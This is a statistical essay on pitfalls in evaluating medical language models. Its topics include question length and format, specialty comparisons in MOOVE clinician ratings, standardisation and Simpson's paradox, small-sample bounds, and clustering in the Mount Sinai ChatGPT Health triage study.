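- *Different kinds of padding.* *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports a test on Korean spelling in which some models suffered most when the padding was English prose.

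Much of this padding runs to thousands of tokens, so the results are more relevant to a doctor who pastes in a whole medical record than to a patient who adds two sentences. The HotpotQA result also suggests that extra text may do more harm when the question already takes several reasoning steps.

Patients' messages differ from exam questions in style as well as length. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite patient messages to sound uncertain, with words such as "maybe", or more expressive, with words like "wow". Other versions changed or removed the patient's gender. Four models and 36 medical students then judged whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources. The models' recommendations changed more than the students' did.

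This dataset measures consistency rather than correctness, and the rewriting may have altered some clinical details. The rewriting also changes style and length together. To separate their effects, a researcher would need another version of each message that adds the same number of words in a neutral style.

Irrelevant detail may also affect specialties unequally. In the tests by Vishwanath and colleagues, accuracy fell by 11.0% on questions about the respiratory system but rose by 2.2% on legal and ethical ones. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) reports that adding distracting sentences to neurosurgery exam questions reduced performance most in neuropathology, especially for open models. If these patterns hold up, specialties could rank differently when questions come from messy notes instead of clean exam questions. However, both findings compare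 many subgroups, so they need to be confirmed with a new set of questions.

### Curved effects and different scales

Fitting a single slope assumes that accuracy moves in one direction as questions get longer, so it can completely miss a peak at intermediate lengths. The Penn State team saw its best ratings between 60 and 250 characters, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) reports that models generally did best on Chinese exam questions with lengths between 60 and 90.

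Suppose a model's accuracy is 70% at 16 words, 75% at 32, 80% at 64, 76% at 128 and 72% at 256, with the same number of questions at each length. A straight line fitted to the log odds is almost flat, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that length doesn't matter.

A spline lets the line bend. In its simplest form, the researcher picks a length k, called a knot, where the slope may change:

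ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂(x − k)₊

Here x is the logarithm of the word count. The last term is zero below the knot and x − k above it, so the slope is β₁ for shorter questions and β₁ + β₂ for longer ones. With a knot at 64 words, this line fits the example almost perfectly. The odds rise by about 30% with each doubling up to 64 words and fall by about 20% with each doubling after that.

A real effect is unlikely to have a sharp corner, so statisticians often use a restricted cubic spline. It joins smooth curves at three to five knots and keeps the line straight beyond the first and last knots, where there are few questions. The researcher should place the knots before looking at the scores, usually at fixed percentiles of length, and then test whether the curved model fits better than the straight one to see if there is good evidence of a bend.

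Even a well-fitted curve applies only to the question lengths in its own study. Penn State's best range ends at 250 characters, or roughly 40 words. Almost every EBMQA question is longer than that, although the EBMQA paper describes its questions as short. A 70-word question would be in the longest quarter of EBMQA, but shorter than the 98-word case about the drowsy man. It would also count as long in the MOOVE ratings, covered in the next section, which split questions at 57 words.

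The studies also measure length in different units. Penn State counted characters in the participant's question, while EBMQA's word counts include instructions and answer options. The padding experiments used tokens, and 5,000 tokens are about 3,750 English words.

### One right answer or several

Answer format can affect a model's score more than question length does. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026) gave five models 114 Swiss exam questions in German, French and Italian. The models averaged 77% accuracy on questions with one right option and 51% on questions with several.

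The odds ratio was 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.78. The interval is wide because only nine questions had several right options, and running five models ten times in three languages didn't increase that number. The published p-value is below 0.001, but the interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014.

The otolaryngology study found a similar pattern. It included 479 questions with several right options, and GPT-4o scored 31.9% on these, compared with 61.0% on single-answer questions.

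Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Both studies gave credit only when the model chose every correct option and no incorrect ones. If a model judges each of five options correctly 87% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only about 50% of the time (0.87⁵). Random guessing also succeeds less often. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time when exactly one option is correct, but about 7% of the time when any combination could be correct.

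Questions with several right answers may also cover harder material. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the format of existing questions, including some from the licensing exam that Korgul and colleagues used. In some questions, models had to list all the correct statements instead of choosing a ready-made combination. In others, the team replaced the right option with "none of the answers is correct". The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 77% on the original questions and 47% on the altered ones.

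This fall reflects both missing knowledge and models' tendencies in choosing options. MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, improved by 3.8 points on the altered Polish exams because it tended to pick "none of the answers is correct". Sadanandan and Behzadan found that shuffling the options changed a medical model's answer 59% of the time.

Answer format, like the mix of recall and what-to-do-next questions, can therefore confound a comparison of specialties. Given the Swiss averages, a specialty where half the questions have several right answers would score about 10 points lower than one where a tenth do. An analysis of specialty or length should include answer format as a predictor or compare only questions in the same format.

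## The MOOVE ratings: specialties that are asked different kinds of question

Features other than answer format can also vary with specialty, and they matter more when each specialty has its own questions, as on MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians rate language models' answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ratings at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Failure rates ranged from zero in general surgery to almost 90% for reading heart traces, but the specialties also differed in question type, question length and the models that answered.

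### How the clinicians scored the answers

The August 2026 paper covers 13 models, 76 specialties and 9,236 prompts. More than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between pairs of answers, without knowing which models had written them. They also gave more than 376,000 ratings on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness.

The rating scale runs from −2, for a dangerous or seriously misleading answer, to +2, for a strong one. An answer scores −1 if it has notable problems, such as wording that could mislead or an important omission. Elhassan and colleagues count any score of −1 or lower as a failure. They call an answer dangerous if it fails on accuracy or harmlessness, so a wrong answer counts as dangerous even if it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

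The paper is mainly about whether clinicians prefer the safer answer. In 46% of comparisons, the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. Most of these were ties, and two safe answers can easily tie. The preferred answer scored lower only 4% of the time. But the most popular model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its answers, compared with 7.2% for a more cautious model.

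### From 0% to 90%

Elhassan and colleagues list the three specialties with the highest share of dangerous answers and three with the lowest:

| Specialty | Dangerous | Failed on accuracy | Failed on harmlessness | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology ECG | 89.9% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 1,226 |
| Pathology | 38.2% | 36.2% | 31.2% | 1,360 |
| Diagnostics | 34.6% | 32.7% | 25.0% | 52 |
| Reproductive health | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2,084 |
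| Endocrinology | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 218 |
| General surgery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the 86-point gap between cardiology ECG and reproductive health, because each has more than a thousand answers. However, the specialties' ranking depends on the criterion. About two-thirds of the ECG answers count as dangerous only because clinicians rated them inaccurate. On harmlessness alone, pathology did worse than ECG reading.

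Elhassan and colleagues warn that the results "should not be interpreted as assigning intrinsic risk to specific specialties or models". They use the table to show that an average can hide large differences in risk, and say that dividing the data by region or type of task might reveal similar differences.

The 89.9% failure rate for ECG is also uncertain. The paper's table of results by model gives ECG failure rates between 35% and 53%, and no weighted average of those could be 89.9%. The two tables must use different answers or different definitions of failure. Both show high failure rates, but 89.9% is best read as a rough estimate.

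### An ECG question is a picture

An electrocardiogram (ECG) shows the heart's electrical activity as a set of wavy lines. Someone who uploads one and asks what is wrong needs the model to read an image, while most other MOOVE questions contain only text (images appeared in 11.5% of contributions). "Cardiology ECG" therefore describes a task as much as a specialty. MOOVE has a separate label for cardiology, and answers under it had a mean harmlessness score of 0.84, on the positive side of the scale.

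The ECG test was limited to models that can process images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Much stronger models have since replaced these two. Elhassan and colleagues attribute the failures to misreading the trace rather than to faulty medical reasoning.

Comparing tasks within a single specialty can separate the effect of the task from that of the specialty. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on the same 2,263 cardiology items, prepared from records at a Shanghai hospital. The items cover 13 tasks, and most scores combine the share of required points in the answer with a rating of its overall quality. The models averaged 86.4 out of 100 for organising written test reports into a summary and 17.3 for reading ECG images.

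That 69-point gap lies entirely within cardiology, whereas the best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored only 9 points more than the weakest. These models would average about 79 on a cardiology test that was nine-tenths report summaries and one-tenth ECGs, but about 24 if the proportions were reversed. Neither average would usefully describe how good the models are at cardiology.

Other tests confirm that ECG images remain difficult for newer models. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, classified features of 13 ECGs with 52% to 65% accuracy. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested models and doctors on 36 ECGs, 24 of them from patients with a blocked heart artery. ChatGPT 5.2 found 13 of the 24, Gemini 3 Pro found 14, a majority vote of five emergency specialists found 16, and a program built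 for the task found 23.

A fair comparison of cardiology with endocrinology would therefore compare only their text questions. Elhassan and colleagues recommend that future analyses separate text-only contributions from the rest. Their data contain about 23,800 text-only contributions.

### Longer questions and different models

The team also divided the prompts at 57 words, the average length. Clinicians marked 23.7% of answers to the shorter prompts as failing on accuracy, compared with 38.7% for the longer ones, so the odds of failure roughly doubled. The models were hardly more cautious with longer prompts. They advised the user to seek more urgent or more expert help in 1.4% of answers, compared with 1.1% for shorter prompts, and refused about 1.5% of the time in both groups.

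Failures on harmlessness rose with question length, from 22.0% to 36.9%, but these figures conflict with the results by model, where no model failed on harmlessness more than 18% of the time. A combined rate must lie between the rates of its parts, so the two analyses cannot describe the same ratings under the same definition of failure. The increase with length is more believable than the exact percentages.

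Prompt length varies greatly by specialty. According to the paper's appendix, geriatrics prompts average 103 words, and 79% are longer than 57 words. In endocrinology, which had one of the lowest failure rates, the average is under 16 words and no prompt is longer than 57. These averages are only a rough guide, because the appendix's table of lengths covers about 540 of the 9,236 prompts.

Length could appear to affect scores if specialties with long prompts were difficult for other reasons. The appendix helps to check this by giving harmlessness scores for different prompt lengths within each specialty. Of the ten specialties that had both prompts of up to 57 words and prompts of more than 114, eight had a lower mean score for the longest prompts. The exceptions were geriatrics and ear, nose and throat medicine, and the latter had only one prompt above 57 words. So the association with length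 also appears within most specialties, but this doesn't show that the extra words caused the failures. Testing that would take experiments that change a question's length while keeping the case the same.

The types of question also differed between specialties. In neurology, 72% of the items were case descriptions, while in ear, nose and throat medicine, 63% were questions about medical knowledge or guidelines. Such differences can change scores considerably. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* reports that nearly every model tested was better at naming the final diagnosis than at choosing diagnostic tests. The gap was 12 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for DeepSeek V3.

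As at Penn State, the mix of models could also create gaps between specialties, because specialties selected models that suited their own work. The harmlessness failure rate was 7.2% for the cautious model and 18.0% for the popular one. A specialty that got 80% of its answers from the cautious model and the rest from the popular one would have a failure rate of 9.4%, compared with 15.8% if the proportions were reversed.

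The same problem affects rankings of models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions from a large collection, using four different mixes of subjects. Changing the mix changed the models' scores and sometimes reversed which of two models scored higher. A MOOVE model that mostly answered ECG questions would look worse than an equally good one that mostly answered questions about contraception.

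### Two equally good specialties with different totals

An invented example shows how length alone can create a gap. Suppose a model fails on 20% of short questions and 40% of long ones in both dermatology and neurology. Dermatologists mostly send short questions, and neurologists mostly send long ones:

| Specialty | Failures on short questions | Failures on long questions | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
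| Dermatology | 36 of 180 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |
| Neurology | 8 of 40 (20%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 72 of 200 (36%) |

The total failure rates differ by 14 points, although the model does equally well in the two specialties at each length. Standardisation removes this gap by working out what each specialty's rate would be if both had the same mix of questions. The researcher first chooses a standard mix. Of the 400 questions here, 220 are short and 180 are long, which gives weights of 55% and 45%. The researcher then multiplies each specialty's failure rate at each length by the corresponding weight and adds the results:

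standardised rate = 0.55 × 20% + 0.45 × 40% = 29%

The answer is 29% for both specialties, so the gap disappears.

Now suppose the model is a little better in neurology, failing on 7 of the 40 short questions (17.5%) and 56 of the 160 long ones (35%). Its overall failure rate in neurology is 31.5% (63 of 200), still above dermatology's 22%, even though neurology has the lower rate at both lengths. After standardisation, the rates are 25.4% for neurology and 29% for dermatology.

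Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), dividing data into groups can make an association between two variables appear, disappear or reverse. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a larger share of recorded patients died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Italy's patients were older on average. Such a reversal cannot happen if the populations being compared have the same mix of groups, so a test designer can prevent it by giving every specialty the same proportions of short and long questions.

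Standardisation can make an estimate less precise. In the invented example, dermatology's 20 long questions are a tenth of its data but carry 45% of the weight in its standardised rate, so the standard error rises from about 3 percentage points to about 5. If a specialty has no long questions, the researcher cannot calculate its standardised rate without guessing how the model would do on them.

Endocrinology has this problem in the MOOVE data. The table shows mean harmlessness scores, where higher is better:

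| Specialty | Up to 57 words | 58–114 words | More than 114 words | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrinology | 1.43 | – | – | 1.43 |
| Infectious diseases | 1.58 | 0.22 | −0.19 | 1.41 |
| Geriatrics | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Internal medicine | 1.66 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 1.15 |

Endocrinology has the highest overall score of the 15 specialties in the appendix, but it has only short prompts. Internal medicine and infectious diseases both score higher on short prompts, but their lower scores on longer prompts bring their overall averages below endocrinology's.

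The ranking of infectious diseases and geriatrics depends on the mix of prompt lengths, because infectious diseases scores higher on short prompts and geriatrics scores higher on medium and long ones. If the standard mix is 80% short, 10% medium and 10% long prompts, infectious diseases scores 1.27 and geriatrics 1.08. If the three lengths have equal weight, geriatrics scores 1.17 and infectious diseases 0.54.

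Curtin and Klein, in *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, a guide for US health statistics, advise against standardising when the choice of standard changes the result of the comparison, because a single number is then misleading. They recommend comparing the groups separately, which for these two specialties means reporting the scores for each length. Regression can adjust for length and several other features at once, but it needs an interaction between specialty and length to show a pattern like this.

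### When the unadjusted rate is the right one

Standardisation helps to show whether a model is worse at neurology than at dermatology when the questions are of similar length. But a neurologist deciding whether to use the model needs the failure rate for the questions they actually ask. If 80% of those questions are long, 36% of the answers will be failures in the first version of the invented example, so the standardised 29% would understate the risk. Similarly, a cardiology ward that wants a model to read ECGs needs the failure rate for ECG images, with no adjustment for image format.

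Curtin and Klein make the same distinction for death rates. The absolute size of an age-adjusted rate has no meaning, so the rate is useful only for comparing populations. The unadjusted rate shows how many people are dying in a town.

Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, argues that statistics alone cannot settle whether to adjust for a variable, because the choice depends on what causes what. Older patients often have several illnesses and take many drugs, so a geriatrician may need a long question to describe the case. The length is then part of what makes geriatrics difficult for a model, and adjusting for it removes some of the difference a researcher may want to measure. But if the questions are long only because one contributor pastes in entire records, the length is an accident of the test, and adjusting for it makes sense.

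The unadjusted rate also describes a clinic's risk only if the test questions resemble the clinic's own. In the part of the MOOVE project run by Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV), 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 cases. In such a collection, a specialty's mix of questions depends on who took part and which cases they thought of. Ordinary requests may be rarer than in daily practice, and cases that someone found interesting may be more common.

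A clinic deciding whether to buy a model can standardise the failure rate to its own mix of questions. The result is more useful for that decision than the unadjusted rate from someone else's test or a rate standardised to an arbitrary mix. In the invented example, if the clinic counts its questions for a month and finds that 70% are short and 30% are long, the expected failure rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40%, or 26%. It could do the same with images if the test includes enough image questions from its specialty.

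### No failures in 41 answers

General surgery had the best result in the MOOVE table, with no dangerous answers. But with only 41 answers, its true failure rate could be well above zero. To find out how far above, a researcher can look for the rate at which 41 answers without a failure would occur only 5% of the time. If the true rate is π and the answers are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − π) multiplied by itself 41 times:

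(1 − π)⁴¹ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.070

The upper 95% limit is therefore about 7%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. A shortcut called the rule of three divides 3 by the number of observations, here 3/41, or 7.3%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that researchers who monitor drug safety use the rule for whole trials and for subgroups such as age bands. It also warns that a drug may be able to cause a side effect even when no cases have been seen.

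Reproductive health had a failure rate of 3.6% (95% Wilson interval 2.9% to 4.5%). General surgery had no failures in 41 answers, but its upper limit of 7% is above that whole interval, so the models could be more dangerous in general surgery than in reproductive health, despite the order in the table. If the true rate in general surgery were also 3.6%, 41 answers would contain no failures about 22% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 3.6% would require 82 answers without a failure.

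Endocrinology's low rate is stronger evidence. One dangerous answer in 218 gives an upper limit of about 2.2%, which is below the whole interval for reproductive health. The difference between the two specialties is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but endocrinology's very short prompts are still a likely explanation.

Even the 7% limit may be too low, because several models often answer the same prompt. If the 41 general surgery answers came from only ten prompts, and the answers to each prompt tended to pass or fail together, the data would be closer to ten independent observations than to 41. If they always did, the upper limit would be 26%.

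The label "general surgery" adds further doubt because MOOVE also has a category called "surgery". That category has a mean harmlessness score of 0.96, the sixth lowest of the 15 specialties in the appendix. A surgeon who read only the line for general surgery would see no failures and miss this lower score.

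## ChatGPT Health: missed emergencies that the overall error rate hides

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service inside ChatGPT. Within days, a team at Mount Sinai in New York sent it 960 queries to see how urgently it would tell people to seek care. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the case needed. The figure spread quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), gives it as the rate for "true emergencies". The 52% figure comes from 64 responses about only two medical cases.

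### Sixty vignettes with sixteen variants each

The team wrote 30 base scenarios across 21 medical fields. Each has two versions, one with only symptoms and history and another that adds findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The team then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by varying four details, with two options for each: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient mentioned someone else's misleading opinion ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and whether something like a lack of insurance stood in the way of care.

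ChatGPT Health had to explain its advice and then choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians from the study team set the correct level using clinical guidelines. For half the vignettes, the clear cases, they accepted only one level. For the other half, they accepted two neighbouring levels. The results for the clear cases were:

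| Correct level | Base scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| All | 15 | 480 | 66.2% | 9.0% | 24.8% |

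Emergencies accounted for 13% of these responses but 33 of the 43 under-triage errors. The overall rate of 9.0% therefore depends on how many emergencies the team included. If half the responses had been to emergencies, with the same error rates for emergencies and non-emergencies, the overall rate would have been 27%.

### Urgency and specialty are mixed up

Urgency cuts across specialties. A lung clinic sees both mild coughs and failing lungs, and a model can handle one well and the other badly. To compare specialties fairly, a test needs cases at each level of urgency in every specialty. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement breaks the clear cases down into 13 domains, and 11 of them have a single base scenario. Six of those show what this does to the ranking:

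| Domain | Its only clear scenario | Correct level | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary | Asthma attack | D | 87.5% (28/32) |
| Haematology | Low platelet count on a routine test | B | 21.9% (7/32) |
| Metabolic | Diabetic ketoacidosis | D | 15.6% (5/32) |
| Endocrine | Mildly underactive thyroid | B | 0% (0/32) |
| Gastrointestinal | Rectal bleeding in a young adult | A | 0% (0/32) |
| Urology | Blood in the urine after exercise | A | 0% (0/32) |

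The pulmonary rate of 87.5% comes from one asthma case. The rates for gastrointestinal medicine and urology are zero because the correct level for their scenarios was A, the lowest, so no answer could under-triage them. Haematology ranks as more dangerous than metabolic medicine, even though untreated ketoacidosis can kill and the haematology errors delayed a check-up that could wait for weeks.

Endocrinologists also treat ketoacidosis, so the team could have filed that scenario under "endocrine" instead of "metabolic". The endocrine domain would then have had five missed emergencies instead of a perfect score. Standardisation cannot make the domains comparable, because no domain has cases at all four levels. According to the supplement, most domains have too few vignettes for "inferential comparison".

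Results for a specialty can look different when a test uses other cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports a test of six models on 50 vignettes, half of them emergencies. The models generally recognised the emergencies and more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be watched at home. Their overall accuracy was 89%, but a program that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% on the same vignettes.

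### The two emergencies

The asthma patient is a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient's blood oxygen is 93–94%, airflow is 62% of the patient's best, and carbon dioxide is slightly raised, an early sign that breathing is failing. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The other patient is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is thirsty and nauseated. The laboratory results show ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

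During peer review, a referee asked about the small number of emergencies. The team then added four textbook ones:

| Emergency | Under-triaged with findings | Under-triaged with symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |
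| All six | 18 of 96 | 15 of 96 | 33 of 192 |

With all six, the under-triage rate falls from 52% to 17%. The referee concluded that the product does better in emergencies than the team had first suggested. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's authors, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but struggled with complicated cases in which time mattered.

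Both the 52% and the 17% depend on which cases the team chose, so neither estimates the rate for emergencies in general. If two of the four textbook emergencies had been slower-building ones that ChatGPT Health missed as often as it missed asthma, the rate for all six emergencies would have been 46%. The team ran the textbook cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the other cases, and OpenAI may have updated the product in between.

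Adding findings raised the under-triage rate for emergencies from 46.9% to 56.2%, but the rate rose only for ketoacidosis and fell slightly for asthma. With so few scenarios, the overall increase may not mean that reassuring test results generally lead the product to underestimate urgency.

### Why 64 responses count as about three

The Wilson interval for 33 misses in 64 responses is 40% to 63% if the responses are independent. But 32 of the 64 responses are to the same asthma attack, and once ChatGPT Health has underestimated that attack ten times, an eleventh miss adds little information.

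The study's tests of a suicide-crisis banner show how similar responses to variants of the same vignette can be. The team ran 16 variants of each of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. The banner never appeared in ten vignettes, appeared all 16 times in two, and appeared only some of the time in the other two. Because results varied so little within each vignette, the effective sample size is much closer to 14 than to the 224 responses collected.

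Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between two responses to the same scenario. ρ is 0 if responses to the same scenario are no more alike than responses to different scenarios, and 1 if every response to a scenario is the same.

The effect on precision follows from adding up variances. Suppose each response has variance σ² and each scenario has m responses. If the responses were independent, their sum would have variance mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes

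mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

For the two emergencies, m is 32. A standard estimate of ρ, which compares variation between scenarios with variation within them, is 0.67. The design effect is therefore 1 + 31 × 0.67 = 21.8, and the effective sample size is 64/21.8, or about 2.9. A Wilson interval based on 2.9 responses runs from 13% to 88%.

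Even this interval is too narrow because it treats ρ as known, and two scenarios are a very poor basis for estimating it. An alternative is to use only the two scenario rates, 87.5% and 15.6%. Their average has a standard error of 36 percentage points. With two observations, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 12.7 instead of 1.96, so it extends 457 points on either side of the average and includes every possible rate from 0% to 100%.

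A referee raised this problem in the peer review file for the ChatGPT Health study, writing that "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". If the team had used its 64 queries to test 32 different emergencies, with two variants of each, the same ρ would give a design effect of 1.67 and an effective sample size of 38.

Clustering can also create an apparent association where there is little evidence of one. ChatGPT Health gave a confidence rating with each answer, and its correct answers had slightly higher ratings on average (79.3% against 76.1%, p < 0.001). When the team allowed for the repeated use of the same vignettes, the p-value rose to 0.47. Apparently, the ratings were higher on easier vignettes but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on any given vignette. High confidence ratings from other chatbots offer patients little reassurance either. In *Single-turn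 emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 under-triaged emergencies came with a high confidence rating.

### Resampling whole scenarios

The cluster bootstrap is a way to get an interval without estimating ρ. It draws whole scenarios instead of single responses, which keeps each cluster together:

1. Draw as many scenarios as the test has, with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
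2. Include all the responses to each scenario drawn, and calculate the under-triage rate.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

A bootstrap should resample the two versions of a case together because they share a diagnosis and a correct answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap with 1,000 draws to calculate their confidence intervals, but reported no interval for the 51.6%.

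Resampling two scenarios can give only three results. A quarter of the draws pick asthma twice and give 87.5%, another quarter pick ketoacidosis twice and give 15.6%, and the rest pick one of each and give 51.6%. The 95% interval is therefore 15.6% to 87.5%. This interval is wide but still misleading, because the bootstrap reuses the same two scenarios and can never produce a rate outside their range. If someone picked two emergencies at random from all possible ones, the interval between their two miss rates would contain the median miss rate only about half the time, not 95% of the time.

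The method works better with more scenarios. For all six emergencies, it gives an interval of 0% to 46%, compared with 13% to 23% if all 192 responses are treated as independent. But six scenarios are still few, and no resampling method can correct for the team having deliberately chosen four of them as textbook cases.

### What a repeated miss does establish

The repeats give a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health under-triages this particular asthma attack. It did so in 28 of 32 responses, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 95%, so the miss wasn't a fluke of one conversation. Asthma attacks are common, and among millions of users, many will be in a similar state. A safety team can act on a reproducible failure like this without knowing how often the product fails in lung disease generally.

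To compare pulmonology with cardiology, a hospital needs that general rate for each specialty, and one asthma case isn't enough to estimate it. A model might handle a collapsed lung or a blood clot in the lung well, or fail at both.

Variants are also the right way to test whether a detail changes the advice. In the vignettes with two acceptable triage levels, adding someone's misleading opinion raised the share of recommendations that shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and sex had no significant effect, although the interval for race was consistent with differences in under-triage between Black and white patients of about −8 to +14 percentage points.

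### Does the forced letter cause the misses?

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose a single letter even if it would normally ask a question first. A reply posted in March 2026 attributed the failures to this format. The revised version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), makes a narrower claim and reports two experiments.

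The first used 17 new scenarios and five models. Accuracy was 63.6% when the prompt was structured and the model had to answer with a letter, and 70.1% when the patient wrote naturally and the model answered in its own words. The largest difference was for an asthma attack. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but each recommended it in all 25 runs when they could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

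In the second experiment, the team took the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes and changed the wording and the answer format separately. Six models answered each version:

| Patient's message | Answer format | Correct, all vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Natural rewrite | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
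| Natural rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text did worse this time, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier general claim that natural conversation fixes triage failures. With natural messages and free answers, the six models had almost the same emergency rate as ChatGPT Health.

Much of that 50% seems to come from converting free-text answers into letters. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scale has no letter for being seen the same day. The two language models used as judges scored the main recommendation, ignored the conditions, and often marked such answers as C. Every under-triaged free-text answer to an emergency got a C. This scoring can penalise advice that a doctor would consider safe, unlike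 the all-or-nothing scoring of exam questions with several right options. A physician who reviewed 23 of the models' answers rated 20 as safe, though the sample was small and deliberately weighted towards difficult cases.

That physician also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, but Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay such a case. The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, so most of the headline rate depends on who is right. A larger panel of emergency physicians who had not seen the models' answers could settle this, but running more variants cannot.

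The reply is also limited because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested general models rather than ChatGPT Health, which ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, according to the Mount Sinai study log. They also used only the basic variant of each vignette, without a friend's opinion or an obstacle to care. Leaving out the opinion can greatly affect the results. In a side test, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the symptoms-only ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in all 8 variants without a misleading opinion, but in only 1 of the 8 with one.

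The 17% and 50% also come from the same two base scenarios, and the team's main tests did not account for that clustering. The experiment is good evidence that format can change the score for these two emergencies, but the size of the effect across a wider range of emergencies is unknown.

### Responses and later tests

The Mount Sinai team does not appear to have published an answer to the reply. In its earlier response to the referees, it said the forced letter gave reproducible results without the need to interpret prose afterwards. It also argued that real users give less complete information, so real performance was unlikely to be better. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised trial that supports the second point. The language model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but accuracy fell sharply when real people supplied the information, partly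 because they left things out.

Conversation could also help, because a model that can ask about breathing or blood sugar may reach the right triage level in its second reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model can ask questions and get the same information. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) lists insufficient information gathering, under-triage and over-triage as separate risks to measure.

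OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continuously updates the model. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The Mount Sinai prompts are public, so anyone can check whether newer versions still miss the asthma attack.

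Tests with more cases have found under-triage rates much lower than 52%. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found rates from 2% (9 of 581 assessments) to 17.2% (151 of 877). These studies covered all levels of urgency, so the 9.0% from Mount Sinai is a closer comparison. The study with the lowest rate also counted only potentially harmful cases as under-triage.

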